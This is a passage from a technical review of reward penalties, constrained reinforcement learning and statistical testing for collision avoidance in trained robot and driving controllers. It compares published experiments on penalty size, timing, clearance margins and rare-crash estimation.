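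Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but disagree that penalties should stay low. A penalty mild enough for a beginner is far too mild for a competent driver, and the reward is supposed to describe the task, which does not change as the robot improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can choose the right penalty first, begin training with a small fraction of it and gradually raise it to the full value as the policy improves. From then on, the policy trains on the intended reward, and the mild early penalties no longer affect which policy is best.

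### Measured effects of penalty size

The break-even calculation describes the best possible policy, but training may produce a different one. Only experiments can show what a given penalty does in practice, and their results have been mixed.

The clearest benefit comes from a very small penalty. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy to steer robots of many shapes towards household objects, using camera images and a written instruction. The network first imitated expert routes and then improved by reinforcement learning in simulated houses. The reward was 10 for finding the object, plus a progress term, minus 0.01 per step. In the original version, a collision reduced the reward only by wasting time. A second version also subtracted 0.1 for a collision.

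They tested both on 2,000 random robot bodies in 2,000 scenes. The penalty cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of episodes without any collision from 46.90% to 60.57%. The success rate slipped from 67.62% to 66.33%. (Their collision rate cannot be a share of episodes, since more than half of the episodes in the original version contained a collision. It is probably a share of steps.)

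Almost 40% of episodes still contained a collision after the change. The size of the penalty may partly explain this. A collision deducts 0.1, the same as ten steps, so it is worth accepting if avoiding it would take much more than ten extra steps. Eftekhar and colleagues also suggest that many collisions may involve objects that never enter the camera's view. A larger penalty would do little to prevent those, though it might make the robot more timid everywhere.

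Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried several sizes of penalty on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They penalized the drone for breaking limits on position, speed and tilt, so their results concern broken limits rather than collisions. The drone could earn at most 1 point per step for staying close to the path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone had to compromise between following the path and obeying the limits.

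| Penalty per step outside the limits | Return in testing, without penalties | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 208.3 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 199.1 | 74.5% |
| above 1 | training did not converge | – |

The return is highest at a penalty of 0.1, but this is not strong evidence, because each row comes from five training runs and the spread within a row is about 15 points. The drone also flew these tests with a safety filter switched on, so the returns reflect the network and the filter together. The failure to converge at penalties above 1 is more informative, because a penalty of 1 only cancels the largest reward the drone can earn in a step. This method could not have set the penalties of 1,000 or 50,000 in the Turtlebot table.

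The same researchers also trained policies to fly a simpler figure of eight at constant height, and tested them on a real drone. A penalty of 1, which had been too heavy for the harder task, worked well on this one. It reduced the share of training steps outside the limits from 47.7% to 14.3%, and the return in the real flights rose from 263.5 to 311.7. This fits Knox and colleagues' argument that a workable weight depends on how well the policy already performs.

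Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) give more direct evidence on timing in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robot searched furnished rooms for a named object, and an episode counted as a success only if the robot touched nothing on the way. An existing navigation network succeeded in 60.0% of episodes. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per collision from the start of training raised the rate to 61.2%, a change smaller than the spread between training runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to over-cautious policies that explore too little.

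They then trained with no penalty for the first million episodes and a penalty of 0.5 for the remaining two million. The collision-free success rate rose to 63.3%. It reached 65.3% when they also gave the policy a prediction, learned during the first stage, of whether a forward move would hit something.

On a real TurtleBot4 in cluttered rooms, the network trained without a penalty completed none of 15 trips cleanly. The version with a penalty from the start completed 1, the version with a delayed penalty 4, and the full method 12. Part of the improvement from 4 to 12 probably came from an extra sensor, because the team used lidar for collision sensing in the real rooms, and the two penalty-only versions took no collision prediction as input. The delayed penalty was also five times as large as the early one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of timing. However, if early penalties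 do make a robot over-cautious, the larger penalty would presumably have done more harm if applied from the start.

The success of the 0.1 penalty in *The One RING* fits the same pattern. That network had learned by imitation to find objects before it was trained with any penalty, which is in effect the first remedy that Knox and colleagues proposed. The studies differ in robots, tasks and reward scales, so they do not establish a rule, but they suggest that the timing of a penalty can matter as much as its size.

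### Setting a limit instead of a price

In a constrained formulation, the designer no longer has to guess the right penalty. The designer assigns a cost *c* to collisions or near misses and sets a limit δ on the expected total cost of an episode. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \delta$$

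An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit on cost is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first policy because it maximizes only the return, while the constrained version has to pick the second to stay within the limit. A penalty could lead to the same choice, but only if the designer knew to set it above 20/7, or about 2.9, per unit of cost.

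The most common algorithms search for that charge during training. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is called the Lagrange multiplier, and after each round they adjust it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J} - \delta)\big)$$

Here *Ĵ* is the average cost measured in recent episodes and η sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which makes the penalty heavier in the next round, and falls when the cost is below it. The policy is therefore always training under an ordinary penalty of size λ, which the program keeps changing until the measured cost matches the limit or stays below it.

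In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this method for a robot that follows one person through a crowd. The robot risks hitting someone if it stays close behind that person, but loses them if it keeps too far from everyone else. The simulated rooms held 40 people and randomly placed obstacles. Three costs measure how far the robot has fallen behind, how deeply it intrudes on a zone around other people, and how deeply it intrudes on a zone around fixed obstacles. Each cost has its own limit, multiplier and network for predicting its future value. The zones around people widen when recent forecasts of their movements have been inaccurate.

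They argue that limits are easier to choose than reward weights. A limit sets how much intrusion is tolerable, whereas the effect of a weight depends on all the other weights and can be seen only after training. They report higher success rates and lower collision rates than optimization-based methods and reduced versions of their own system. But their limits apply to closeness. An actual collision still brings a fixed negative reward, and the designer must choose its size.

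The method has its own problems in training. The multiplier λ responds only to violations that have already happened, so the policy can break the limit many times before λ is high enough. The policy also breaks the limit most often early in training, so λ can rise fastest when Knox and colleagues would keep the penalty small. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, saw something like this when they trained a car to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. With the standard update, the reward dropped sharply early in training and varied more between runs. Training was steadier with an update that also responds to the current size of the violation and to whether the cost is rising. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a drone with constrained policy optimization, a different algorithm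 for the same formulation, it did not converge.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

A limit on expected cost applies to an average, so a policy can respect it and still collide. Suppose the Turtlebot incurs a cost of 1 for each collision, the rest of its reward stays the same, and the limit is 0.001, or one collision per thousand trips. Suppose also that the gap leads to a crash in 1% of attempts and the long route never does. Without the limit or discounting, the best policy always takes the gap, because 1% is below the break-even risk of 1.5%. With the limit, the policy cannot take the gap on every trip.

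However, it can take the gap on one trip in ten. Its expected cost is then exactly 0.001, and its return is higher than if it always took the long route, so this is the best policy the limit allows. The corresponding multiplier is about 1.55, at which both routes have the same value and the policy can divide its trips between them. Over 100,000 trips, the robot would have about 100 collisions without breaking the constraint.

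The collision rate is also an average over places. A robot that collides 10% of the time at one awkward doorway can still have an overall rate of one in a thousand if it passes through that doorway in only 1% of episodes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a question for students about whether a limit on expected cost or a condition on every state better suits collision avoidance, and which better suits an average delay budget. Limiting the average makes sense for delays because fast responses make up for slow ones, but trips without a collision do not make up for a crash in the same way.

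A designer can set the limit to zero, as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for groups of simulated agents that must not collide. Measured collisions can't fall below this limit, so the multiplier never falls, and it keeps rising as long as any collisions occur. In practice the program caps the multiplier. Once it reaches the cap, a collision again carries a finite penalty and has a break-even risk.

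Adding up costs over time causes a different problem. A hundred steps with a cost of 0.01 each and a single step with a cost of 1 both total 1, although the first may be a robot brushing the edge of a safety zone and the second a crash. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) therefore replaces the sum with a smooth approximation of the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa c_i}\right)$$

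With κ set to 10 for illustration, the hundred mild steps give 0.01 and the episode with the single bad step gives 0.54, so the worst moments now dominate. Because the calculation covers a whole batch of training flights, a bad moment in one flight also stands out among many good flights. However, the calculation still covers only the flights that the program simulated.

Jiang and colleagues limited the expected total cost to 1.0, with later costs discounted. A single step costs at most 1, so a run could include one maximum-cost step on average and stay within the limit. None of their three versions hit the obstacle in any of ten simulated runs, which is better than the limit required. However, all the runs used one stationary obstacle in the same place, and a policy with a 5% chance of crashing in each run would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten without a crash. The car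 finished the manoeuvre properly in 100%, 90% or 70% of runs, depending on the version.

Krasowski (2024) groups reward penalties and Lagrangian limits as "soft constraints" in her dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. Their advantage is that they need no model of the vehicle or its surroundings, and she considers them suitable where a violation would not be catastrophic. Both provide safety "in expectation only". The expectation is an average over the training episodes, so a robot that meets its limit across a thousand simulated rooms may exceed it in an office furnished unlike any of them.

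## How trained controllers behave near obstacles

A trained robot can hit a chair because of a reward error or a learning error. In a reward error, the policy that earns the highest return is unsafe. For example, the Turtlebot takes a narrow gap with a 1% chance of crashing because 1% is below its break-even risk. In a learning error, a safer policy would earn a higher return, but training failed to find it.

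More training will not fix an error in the reward, because it only brings the robot closer to an unwanted policy. If the robot has instead failed to maximise its current reward, a better reward may not help. Telling these two errors apart requires knowing whether a safer policy would score higher under the same reward, which nobody can compute for most navigation tasks. The clearest evidence therefore comes from tasks small enough to analyse.

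### Why paths drift towards the surface

A penalty that applies only on contact is zero whether the robot clears an obstacle by a millimetre or a metre. The shortest path round a pillar lies against its surface, as a taut string would, and every extra centimetre of clearance makes the path longer. If the reward function penalises path length and gives no reward for clearance, the best policy is to pass as close as possible without touching.

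For the Turtlebot, this incentive to save steps comes mostly from discounting. An extra step adds a time penalty of only 0.001, but when 3.5 points of reward are still ahead, delaying them by one step lowers their discounted value by about 0.035.

Uncertainty during training encourages a controller to keep farther from obstacles. If the wheels slip or the obstacle shifts a little, a pass at one centimetre sometimes ends in contact, so passing that close carries an expected penalty. The best policy then keeps a margin that suits the disturbances in the training data, and the reward does not favour a larger one.

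### An arm among hidden pillars

Ziyi Hao measured this effect in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated robot arm has to move its hand past two upright pillars to a goal. The network receives the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars. It can still learn to avoid them because they stand in the same place in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 millimetres. The pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres during training and up to 55 millimetres when Hao tested the trained policies.

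At each step the arm loses its distance to the goal in metres, plus 0.05, plus 0.2 if the hand is inside a pillar. It earns 5 for arriving and a little for progress. The hand can pass straight through a pillar, and the episode continues. A second version of the reward adds a proximity penalty within 80 millimetres of each pillar:

$$r = -1.5\left(\frac{80 - d}{80}\right)^2$$

where *d* is the clearance in millimetres. A step at 10 millimetres costs about 1.15 under this rule, and a step at 48 millimetres costs 0.24. The difference is worth 18 steps of the time penalty, so a modest detour pays for itself.

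Hao used PPO to train 30 policies on each version, with different random seeds, and tested each policy on 50 goals. Hao also trained two batches of ten policies with no proximity penalty but a much larger collision penalty. Success means reaching the goal without entering a pillar.

| Reward | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Success, 30 mm | Success, 40 mm | Success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
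| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

At the training radius, the two main versions have similar success rates of 92.5% and 94.3%, a difference that is not statistically significant, but they take different paths. Neither policy receives any information about the pillars, so each follows the same path whatever the pillars' size. Without the proximity penalty, the hand passes on average 39.6 millimetres from the centre of a pillar, which is inside a pillar with a 40-millimetre radius. With the penalty, the average distance is 77.9 millimetres, which leaves room even when the radius is 55 millimetres.

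### Why a larger collision penalty did not help much

The proximity penalty also applies inside the pillars, where it raises the penalty for each step from 0.2 to 1.7. The improvement could therefore have come from the larger penalty for collisions and had little to do with clearance. The batches with collision penalties of 5 and 10, which are 25 and 50 times the original, test this. A penalty of 5 left the clearance almost unchanged. A penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0% and nearly doubled the average clearance, but unevenly. Only two of the ten policies trained with it succeeded at least half the time with the largest pillars, compared with all 30 trained with the proximity penalty.

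This is roughly what the taut-string argument predicts. A larger penalty lowers the reward for touching a pillar but does not change the reward anywhere outside it. It can still add some margin, because the pillars drift and a close pass occasionally becomes a collision, which may explain the increase to 17.3 millimetres. Hao tested only these two penalties at length and does not rule out that a still larger one would work, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

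Giving the policies better information did not help either. Hao trained another 20 policies with each reward and gave them the position of each pillar and the clearance from its surface. Those trained without the proximity penalty still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest. Hao suggests, but did not test, that a detour did not increase the total reward when the penalty for a step inside a pillar was only 0.2. The arithmetic supports this, because an extra step a quarter of a metre from the goal adds penalties of 0.25 for distance and 0.05 for time, which together exceed the penalty for a step inside the pillar. If Hao is right, these policies had the information they needed to avoid the pillars, but the reward favoured driving through them.

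Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced the same pattern. Their clearances were about 8 millimetres without the proximity penalty and 54 and 64 millimetres with it.

### What the proximity penalty costs

The extra clearance lengthens the path by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 metres, and seems to make the task harder to learn. At the training radius, the policies with the proximity penalty never collided, but they failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of episodes, mostly when the goal lay at the far edge of the workspace. Halving the penalty's weight cut the clearance to 25 millimetres and raised the collision rate with the largest pillars to about 43%. Doubling it nearly eliminated collisions, but three of the ten policies hardly ever reached the goal.

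The margin is also fixed, because the policy cannot detect a pillar's extra width and so does not move further out to avoid it. With the largest pillars, 5.3% of episodes contained a collision. A classical planner that used the pillars' positions and sizes never collided and kept about 49 millimetres of clearance at every radius, although its paths were more than twice as long.

These results come from one simulated task with a single layout of pillars that the arm can pass through. The simulator checked only the hand for collisions. Hao did not vary the radius during training, which would have encouraged a wider margin even with a contact-only penalty. The experiment gives strong evidence for the mechanism, but we can infer little from its percentages about a mobile robot with lidar.

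### When training stops short of the best policy

Some of Hao's results look more like learning errors. At the training radius, 21 of the 30 policies without the proximity penalty stopped colliding in the periodic tests before training ended. The other nine, trained with the same reward on the same task, still collided at the end. With the proximity penalty, all 30 stopped, and the typical run did so at least eight times sooner. Penalizing the robot before contact therefore changed which paths were best and also helped training find collision-free ones.

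In preliminary runs, Hao ended each episode at the first collision, and the policies trained without the proximity penalty collided in every episode. Hao does not explain why, but an arm that cannot yet reach the goal loses reward at every step. Crashing early may therefore have lost the least reward, as it did for the robot that circled without finding its target. If so, this was a learning error, because an arm that reaches the goal scores far higher.

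Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, looked for learning errors in a task where mistakes would be hard to blame on the reward. Their simulated robot had to stay near the centre of a three-metre square while up to three round obstacles, each a metre across, moved at random. The robot had no inertia and could travel at 2 metres per second, twice as fast as the obstacles. At every step, its penalty was its distance from the centre plus 500 times the fraction by which it overlapped an obstacle.

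An overlap of 20%, which Andersson and Doherty counted as a hard collision, brings a penalty of 100 points in a single step. Staying two metres from the centre forever would bring a total discounted penalty of only 50 points at their discount factor of 0.96. Under this reward, light touches may be worth accepting, but hard collisions are not. Andersson and Doherty also had reason to believe that a safe policy existed, because networks trained by imitation had already handled harder versions of the problem.

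The robot was trained with PPO, using five random seeds. It learned quickly with stationary obstacles but needed at least ten times as much experience with moving ones. After 40 million steps, or about 46 days of simulated time, it still had one hard collision with moving obstacles every five to ten minutes. Runs of up to 120 million steps with more conservative settings reduced the collision rate only slightly. A logarithmic plot of the learning curve showed that some runs were still improving very slowly and others seemed to be stuck, although on an ordinary plot learning seemed to have levelled off after five million steps.

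### Exploration noise and local minima

Andersson and Doherty then simplified the task further to find the cause. Their test robot moved along a line towards a goal covered by an obstacle, and had to get as close as possible without touching the obstacle. One possible cause was exploration noise, the random variation that PPO adds to the robot's actions so that it tries alternatives. In the finished policy, a random movement can push the robot into the obstacle, so the best policy has no noise, and training has to reduce it gradually.

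The amount of noise had little effect on learning speed when the robot moved exactly as commanded. But when its movements were slightly random, learning was much slower with low noise. Training therefore slows down as the policy approaches the precision it needs near the obstacle. Andersson and Doherty suggest this may contribute to the remaining collisions, but do not claim to have proved it.

The other suspected cause was local minima. A policy is at a local minimum when every small change makes it worse, although a very different policy would be better. The researchers placed the robot near a poor solution among a few obstacles. Even with high noise and a long planning horizon, four out of five runs settled on that solution. The robot then gets stuck, which is worse among moving obstacles than in a static scene because it may be in somebody's path.

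They adjusted PPO's settings one at a time, so they do not conclude that it cannot solve the task. A thorough search over combinations might have found some that work. Still, a heavy penalty and plenty of training did not produce reliable avoidance, even though the robot and its surroundings were far simpler than a Turtlebot in an office.

### A learned policy beside the computed optimum

Andersson and Doherty had to infer that a better policy existed, but Garg, Chiang and colleagues calculated one in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies to Formal Methods* (2019). They used stochastic reachability, which works backwards from collisions to find the lowest achievable collision probability from each position and the action that achieves it. The calculation needs a model of how obstacles move and quickly becomes too large, so they applied it to a single obstacle.

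The policies were trained among 50 obstacles that moved faster than the robot. The robot could travel at 1 metre per second, while the obstacles either kept to 2.5 metres per second or changed speed at random between 1.5 and 4.5. The robot received the last five scans from a 72-beam lidar. It earned 0.25 for each step without a collision and lost 5 for a collision, which ended the episode. It had no target to reach, so the reward involved no trade-off between safety and speed.

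The learned policies did well by the usual standard, surviving 20 seconds without a collision in 95% of runs with steady obstacles and 80% of runs with unpredictable ones. A non-learned method, which uses the one-obstacle calculation to repel the robot from each obstacle in turn, survived in 82% and 65% of runs, respectively. The comparison slightly favors the learned policies because Garg and colleagues picked the versions with the highest survival rates during training.

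The A3C algorithm trains an action network that steers the robot and a value network that estimates the return. With suitable scaling, the value network's output can serve as an estimate of collision risk. This estimate was close to the calculated risk, with a mean squared error as low as 0.005 at the end of training. The estimates developed in stages. They were essentially random at first. The robot then went through a period of approaching obstacles, later avoided them as if they were standing still, and took their motion into account only in the last stage.

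The action network was much less accurate. It sometimes directed the robot to try to outrun an obstacle moving at two and a half times its speed, and when obstacles were unpredictable, it sometimes steered the robot towards the approaching one. When Garg and colleagues simulated these actions from many starting positions, the robot collided noticeably more often than the calculated optimum in some regions.

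They then bypassed the action network and took whichever action had the highest estimated value. With a steady obstacle this clearly reduced collisions, so the trained system already had the information to avoid collisions better, but the action network was not using it. With an unpredictable obstacle the change helped only a little, presumably because the value estimates were less accurate. Quadrupling the number of lidar beams or enlarging the networks did not help.

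The comparison is imperfect because a policy trained in a crowd may have learned behavior that suits a crowd but looks odd beside a single obstacle. However, both networks trained in the same crowd, so that difference in setting cannot easily explain why the value network's estimates indicated better actions than the action network took.

### Good estimates and poor actions

Later work has found the same split outside navigation. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that improve the action network in small steps, each towards a slightly higher estimated value. This works if the values form a single hill, but unsafe actions can divide it into several. For example, if an obstacle stands straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be good while driving straight is bad. A network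 that starts on the lower hill stays there because it would have to pass through worse actions to reach the higher one.

*AFU* (2024) describes a toy task in which the SAC algorithm's policy settled on an inferior action even though its value network became extremely accurate.

Jain and colleagues propose training several action networks and taking whichever suggested action has the highest estimated value. To train each additional network, they raise every estimated value below the best one found so far to that level, which removes the lower peaks. This outperformed single networks and several other designs in simulated locomotion with restricted movements, manipulation and recommendation tasks. They did not test it on obstacle avoidance, and A3C updates its action network differently, so their explanation is consistent with Garg's findings but does not confirm them.

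A Turtlebot controller trained by Double DQN cannot make this error, because it has no separate action network, but it still depends on accurate value estimates. Choosing among several suggested actions also depends on them, and helps little when they are wrong, as with Garg's unpredictable obstacles.

### Why the last collisions are hard to remove

An untrained robot crashes constantly, so its training data includes many crashes. As it improves, these examples become rare. Suppose the Turtlebot crashes on one trip in a thousand. A batch of 100 training episodes will then contain no crash nine times out of ten. Without discounting, a crash halfway through the 200-step trip lowers that trip's return by about 3.4 points, so these crashes lower the average return by only 0.0034. Saving three or four steps per trip would raise the average by as much. With discounting, saving a single step would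 raise the return more than avoiding the crashes would. In both cases, every episode would provide evidence for the shorter route.

Crashes this rare also make it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Showing with reasonable confidence that new weights had halved the crash rate would take about 24,000 trips with the old weights and another 24,000 with the new. For comparison, Amir and colleagues trained each of their Turtlebot controllers for at most 100,000 episodes.

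Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the problem mathematically. A training update is an average over many samples, each of which suggests a small change to the weights. Suppose only a fraction ρ of them carry information about safety. The rest suggest changes that cancel out on average but still scatter, which adds noise. If the scatter is similar in both groups, the variance of the update is at least

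$$\frac{1}{\rho}$$

times what it would be if the program could ignore the uninformative samples. When one sample in a million matters, the factor is a million. Liu and Feng consider the assumption of similar scatter most plausible early in training, whereas a robot's crashes are rarest late, so the exact factor is doubtful. The general difficulty does not depend on it.

One response is to train only on the informative samples, which the program must first identify. Liu and Feng point out that these must include near misses as well as crashes, because the algorithm has to compare actions that led to contact with actions that avoided it. Most of a crash recording may also be irrelevant, since nothing in it was dangerous until the last second or two.

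### More practice near obstacles

Several recent methods increase the share of dangerous moments in the training data. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot for cluttered spaces, saves the states shortly before a collision and restarts the robot from them so that it can retry the difficult passage at once. Restarts are rare at first, so that the robot learns to reach goals, and become more frequent as it gets better at that. Wang and colleagues (2026) tested collision budgets for the same purpose, which let the robot keep driving after a crash.

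Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to search rooms for objects. They collected collision data in a first stage of training without a collision penalty, so examples were available to train the collision predictor before the penalty made collisions rare.

Training on too many failures can make a robot overly cautious. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) trained a policy on 200,000 recorded samples, a tenth of them from collisions. To avoid this caution, its algorithm deliberately drew on the collision data much less often, at a ratio of 0.015 when updating the value network. The paper reports a collision rate 5.34% lower than that of a policy that only imitated successful runs. It attributes the improvement to how the algorithm used the failures, as simply adding them to the data was not enough.

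These methods provide more examples of dangers the robot has already met. They do not produce examples of obstacles that the simulator never contains.

### What larger simulations change

The other response to rare collisions is to simulate far more driving. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a small network with PPO for about two billion steps, 50 times as many as Andersson and Doherty's 40 million. Training took 24 hours on one graphics processor. It used self-play, in which copies of the same policy drove every car in a scene. Each scene came from a recording of real traffic, lasted nine seconds and had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. A car earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision.

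In 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on, an average of 0.44% of the cars in each scene collided. Cornelisse and colleagues equate this to about one crash every 30 minutes of driving, and describe it as much better than earlier learned drivers but well below human ability. In roughly 9% of scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or did not reach its destination. Performance was still improving slowly when training stopped. Many of the worst failures happened at crowded junctions and in roundabouts, which are rare in the data.

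Unusual tasks revealed the policy's weaknesses more clearly. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those same scenes restored the arrival rate to 100%. Once someone has found such a weakness, targeted training can evidently fix it quickly.

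Some of the other collisions may result from errors in the reward. Cars in this simulation keep driving after a crash, so a car that hits another once and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, while one that waits and runs out of time scores 0. Cornelisse and colleagues found more collisions in scenes with distant goals, where cars tried to squeeze past others before the nine-second limit. More training would not discourage this, because the reward favors squeezing past whenever waiting means missing the goal.

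In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play for 100 billion steps. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. It caused about ten times as many when a standard rule-based model controlled the other cars, which then kept to their lanes and followed the vehicle in front. This number did not fall steadily with more training. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap in collisions between the two settings.

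This failure doesn't quite fit either kind of error, because the policy had learned to drive well in the traffic it trained with and was then tested in different traffic, much as Hao's test used wider pillars. One remedy is to vary the traffic during training. GigaFlow, a 2025 system, trained a single policy under many different reward weights, so that the policy practised against a range of driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues credit the system with robust driving. The training took ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

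Distelzweig and colleagues used a similar technique to create aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and tested each in rule-based traffic. The aggressive driver collided most often, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. They think the cautious driver's hesitation in dense traffic provoked dangerous situations. If they are right, a reward that favours caution can also lead to collisions, and their number depends on how the other drivers behave.

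## What testing can show about collisions

Researchers usually test a trained controller on a batch of simulated episodes and report a success rate, a collision rate or both. In the collision-budget experiments of Wang and colleagues, an episode counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal in time without hitting anything. A robot that freezes therefore lowers the success rate as much as one that crashes, so judging safety also requires the collision rate.

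Both rates estimate an average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines policy evaluation as estimating mean performance over a distribution of environments, meaning the situations the robot may meet, weighted by how often each occurs. In a simulator, the designer programs this distribution. For the Turtlebot, it would follow from the rules that place the robot, the target and the furniture at the start of each episode.

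### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot collides in a fraction *p* of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability of getting through *n* episodes without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest collision rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

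If a robot completes n test episodes without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate per episode is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. After 1,000 collision-free episodes, the bound is 0.3%. "95% confidence" means that a robot with a higher collision rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. The true rate could be zero or 0.2%.

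| Episodes without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The last row is the target of one collision in a million episodes. If an episode takes a minute, three million episodes amount to 5.7 years of continuous driving, or nearly seven months on one simulator running at ten times real time. Running that many episodes is feasible on a cluster of computers but impractical on a physical robot. Less strict targets need far fewer episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a way to certify policies from tests alone, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

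Collisions during the test raise the number of episodes needed. With one collision, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so a bound of one in a million would take 4.7 million or 6.3 million episodes.

The bound also applies only to the average collision rate. The robot that crashes only at one awkward doorway, with an overall collision rate of one in a thousand, has a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 episodes without a collision. The bound of 0.3% would then be correct, even though the robot would crash on one in ten passes through that doorway.

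### Independent episodes and a fixed policy

*Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses the exact form of this bound to rate the risk of planned paths, and states that the bound requires a fixed policy and runs that are independent samples from the same distribution. The bound applies to the robot in service only if that distribution also matches the conditions of use.

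Trials can easily be less independent than they seem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous stretch of running. In simulation, they usually share a layout. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, says that what matters for a claim about unseen objects is how many objects the researchers tried, not how many trials they ran with each. By the same reasoning, 1,000 collision-free episodes in 20 rooms count as 20 samples for predicting how the robot will do in a new room. According to the table, the robot could then still collide in up to 13.9% of new rooms.

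The formula applies only to a fixed policy, so if engineers retrain the network after a crash, the count of clean episodes restarts at zero. Choosing the best of many policies by their test results can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose all 780 Turtlebot controllers had a true collision rate of 1%, and each drove 300 test episodes. About 38 would finish without a collision by luck, and applying the formula to any of them would wrongly put its collision rate below 1%. Testing the chosen controller again on fresh episodes corrects this.

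### When the robot leaves the test distribution

Running more episodes cannot make up for testing in the wrong conditions. Wang and colleagues' robots succeeded less often in a new environment than in the one they trained in, and Distelzweig and colleagues' simulated cars collided far more often in unfamiliar traffic. In both cases, a bound that was valid in the familiar setting could have been badly wrong in the new one.

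Sensor faults change the conditions without anything moving in the room. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, measured their effect in a simulated maze 10 metres square. The robot had 20 lidar readings. In each episode the program placed a rectangular zone at random, and while the robot was inside it, every reading carried strong random noise of up to five metres. (They had to stop using lidar readings to detect collisions, because the noise could have triggered false ones.)

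With a zone measuring 7 by 7 metres, the success rate of a policy trained by TD3 fell from 87.2% to 51.4%. For PPO it fell from 83.0% to 35.2%. Wisniewski and colleagues then trained PPO with small noise zones and plotted 100 runs of each policy:

| PPO policy | Test condition | Arrived | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Trained without noise | 7 × 7 m noise zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
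| Trained with noise | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Trained with noise | 7 × 7 m noise zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise greatly raised the success rate in the noise zone, but it also more than doubled the crashes. The policy trained without noise mostly stopped when its readings became nonsense, which is what an engineer would want, though nobody had trained it to. Wisniewski and colleagues think it stopped because the noisy readings were unlike any in its training.

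The reward explains the riskier behaviour. The robot earned 1 for arriving, lost 1 for crashing, and lost 1/50 for every other step. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so standing still for a whole episode scored −1. Without discounting, a blind dash that ends after 20 steps scores 0.62 if it arrives and −1.38 if it crashes, so on average it beats standing still if it arrives at least about one time in five.

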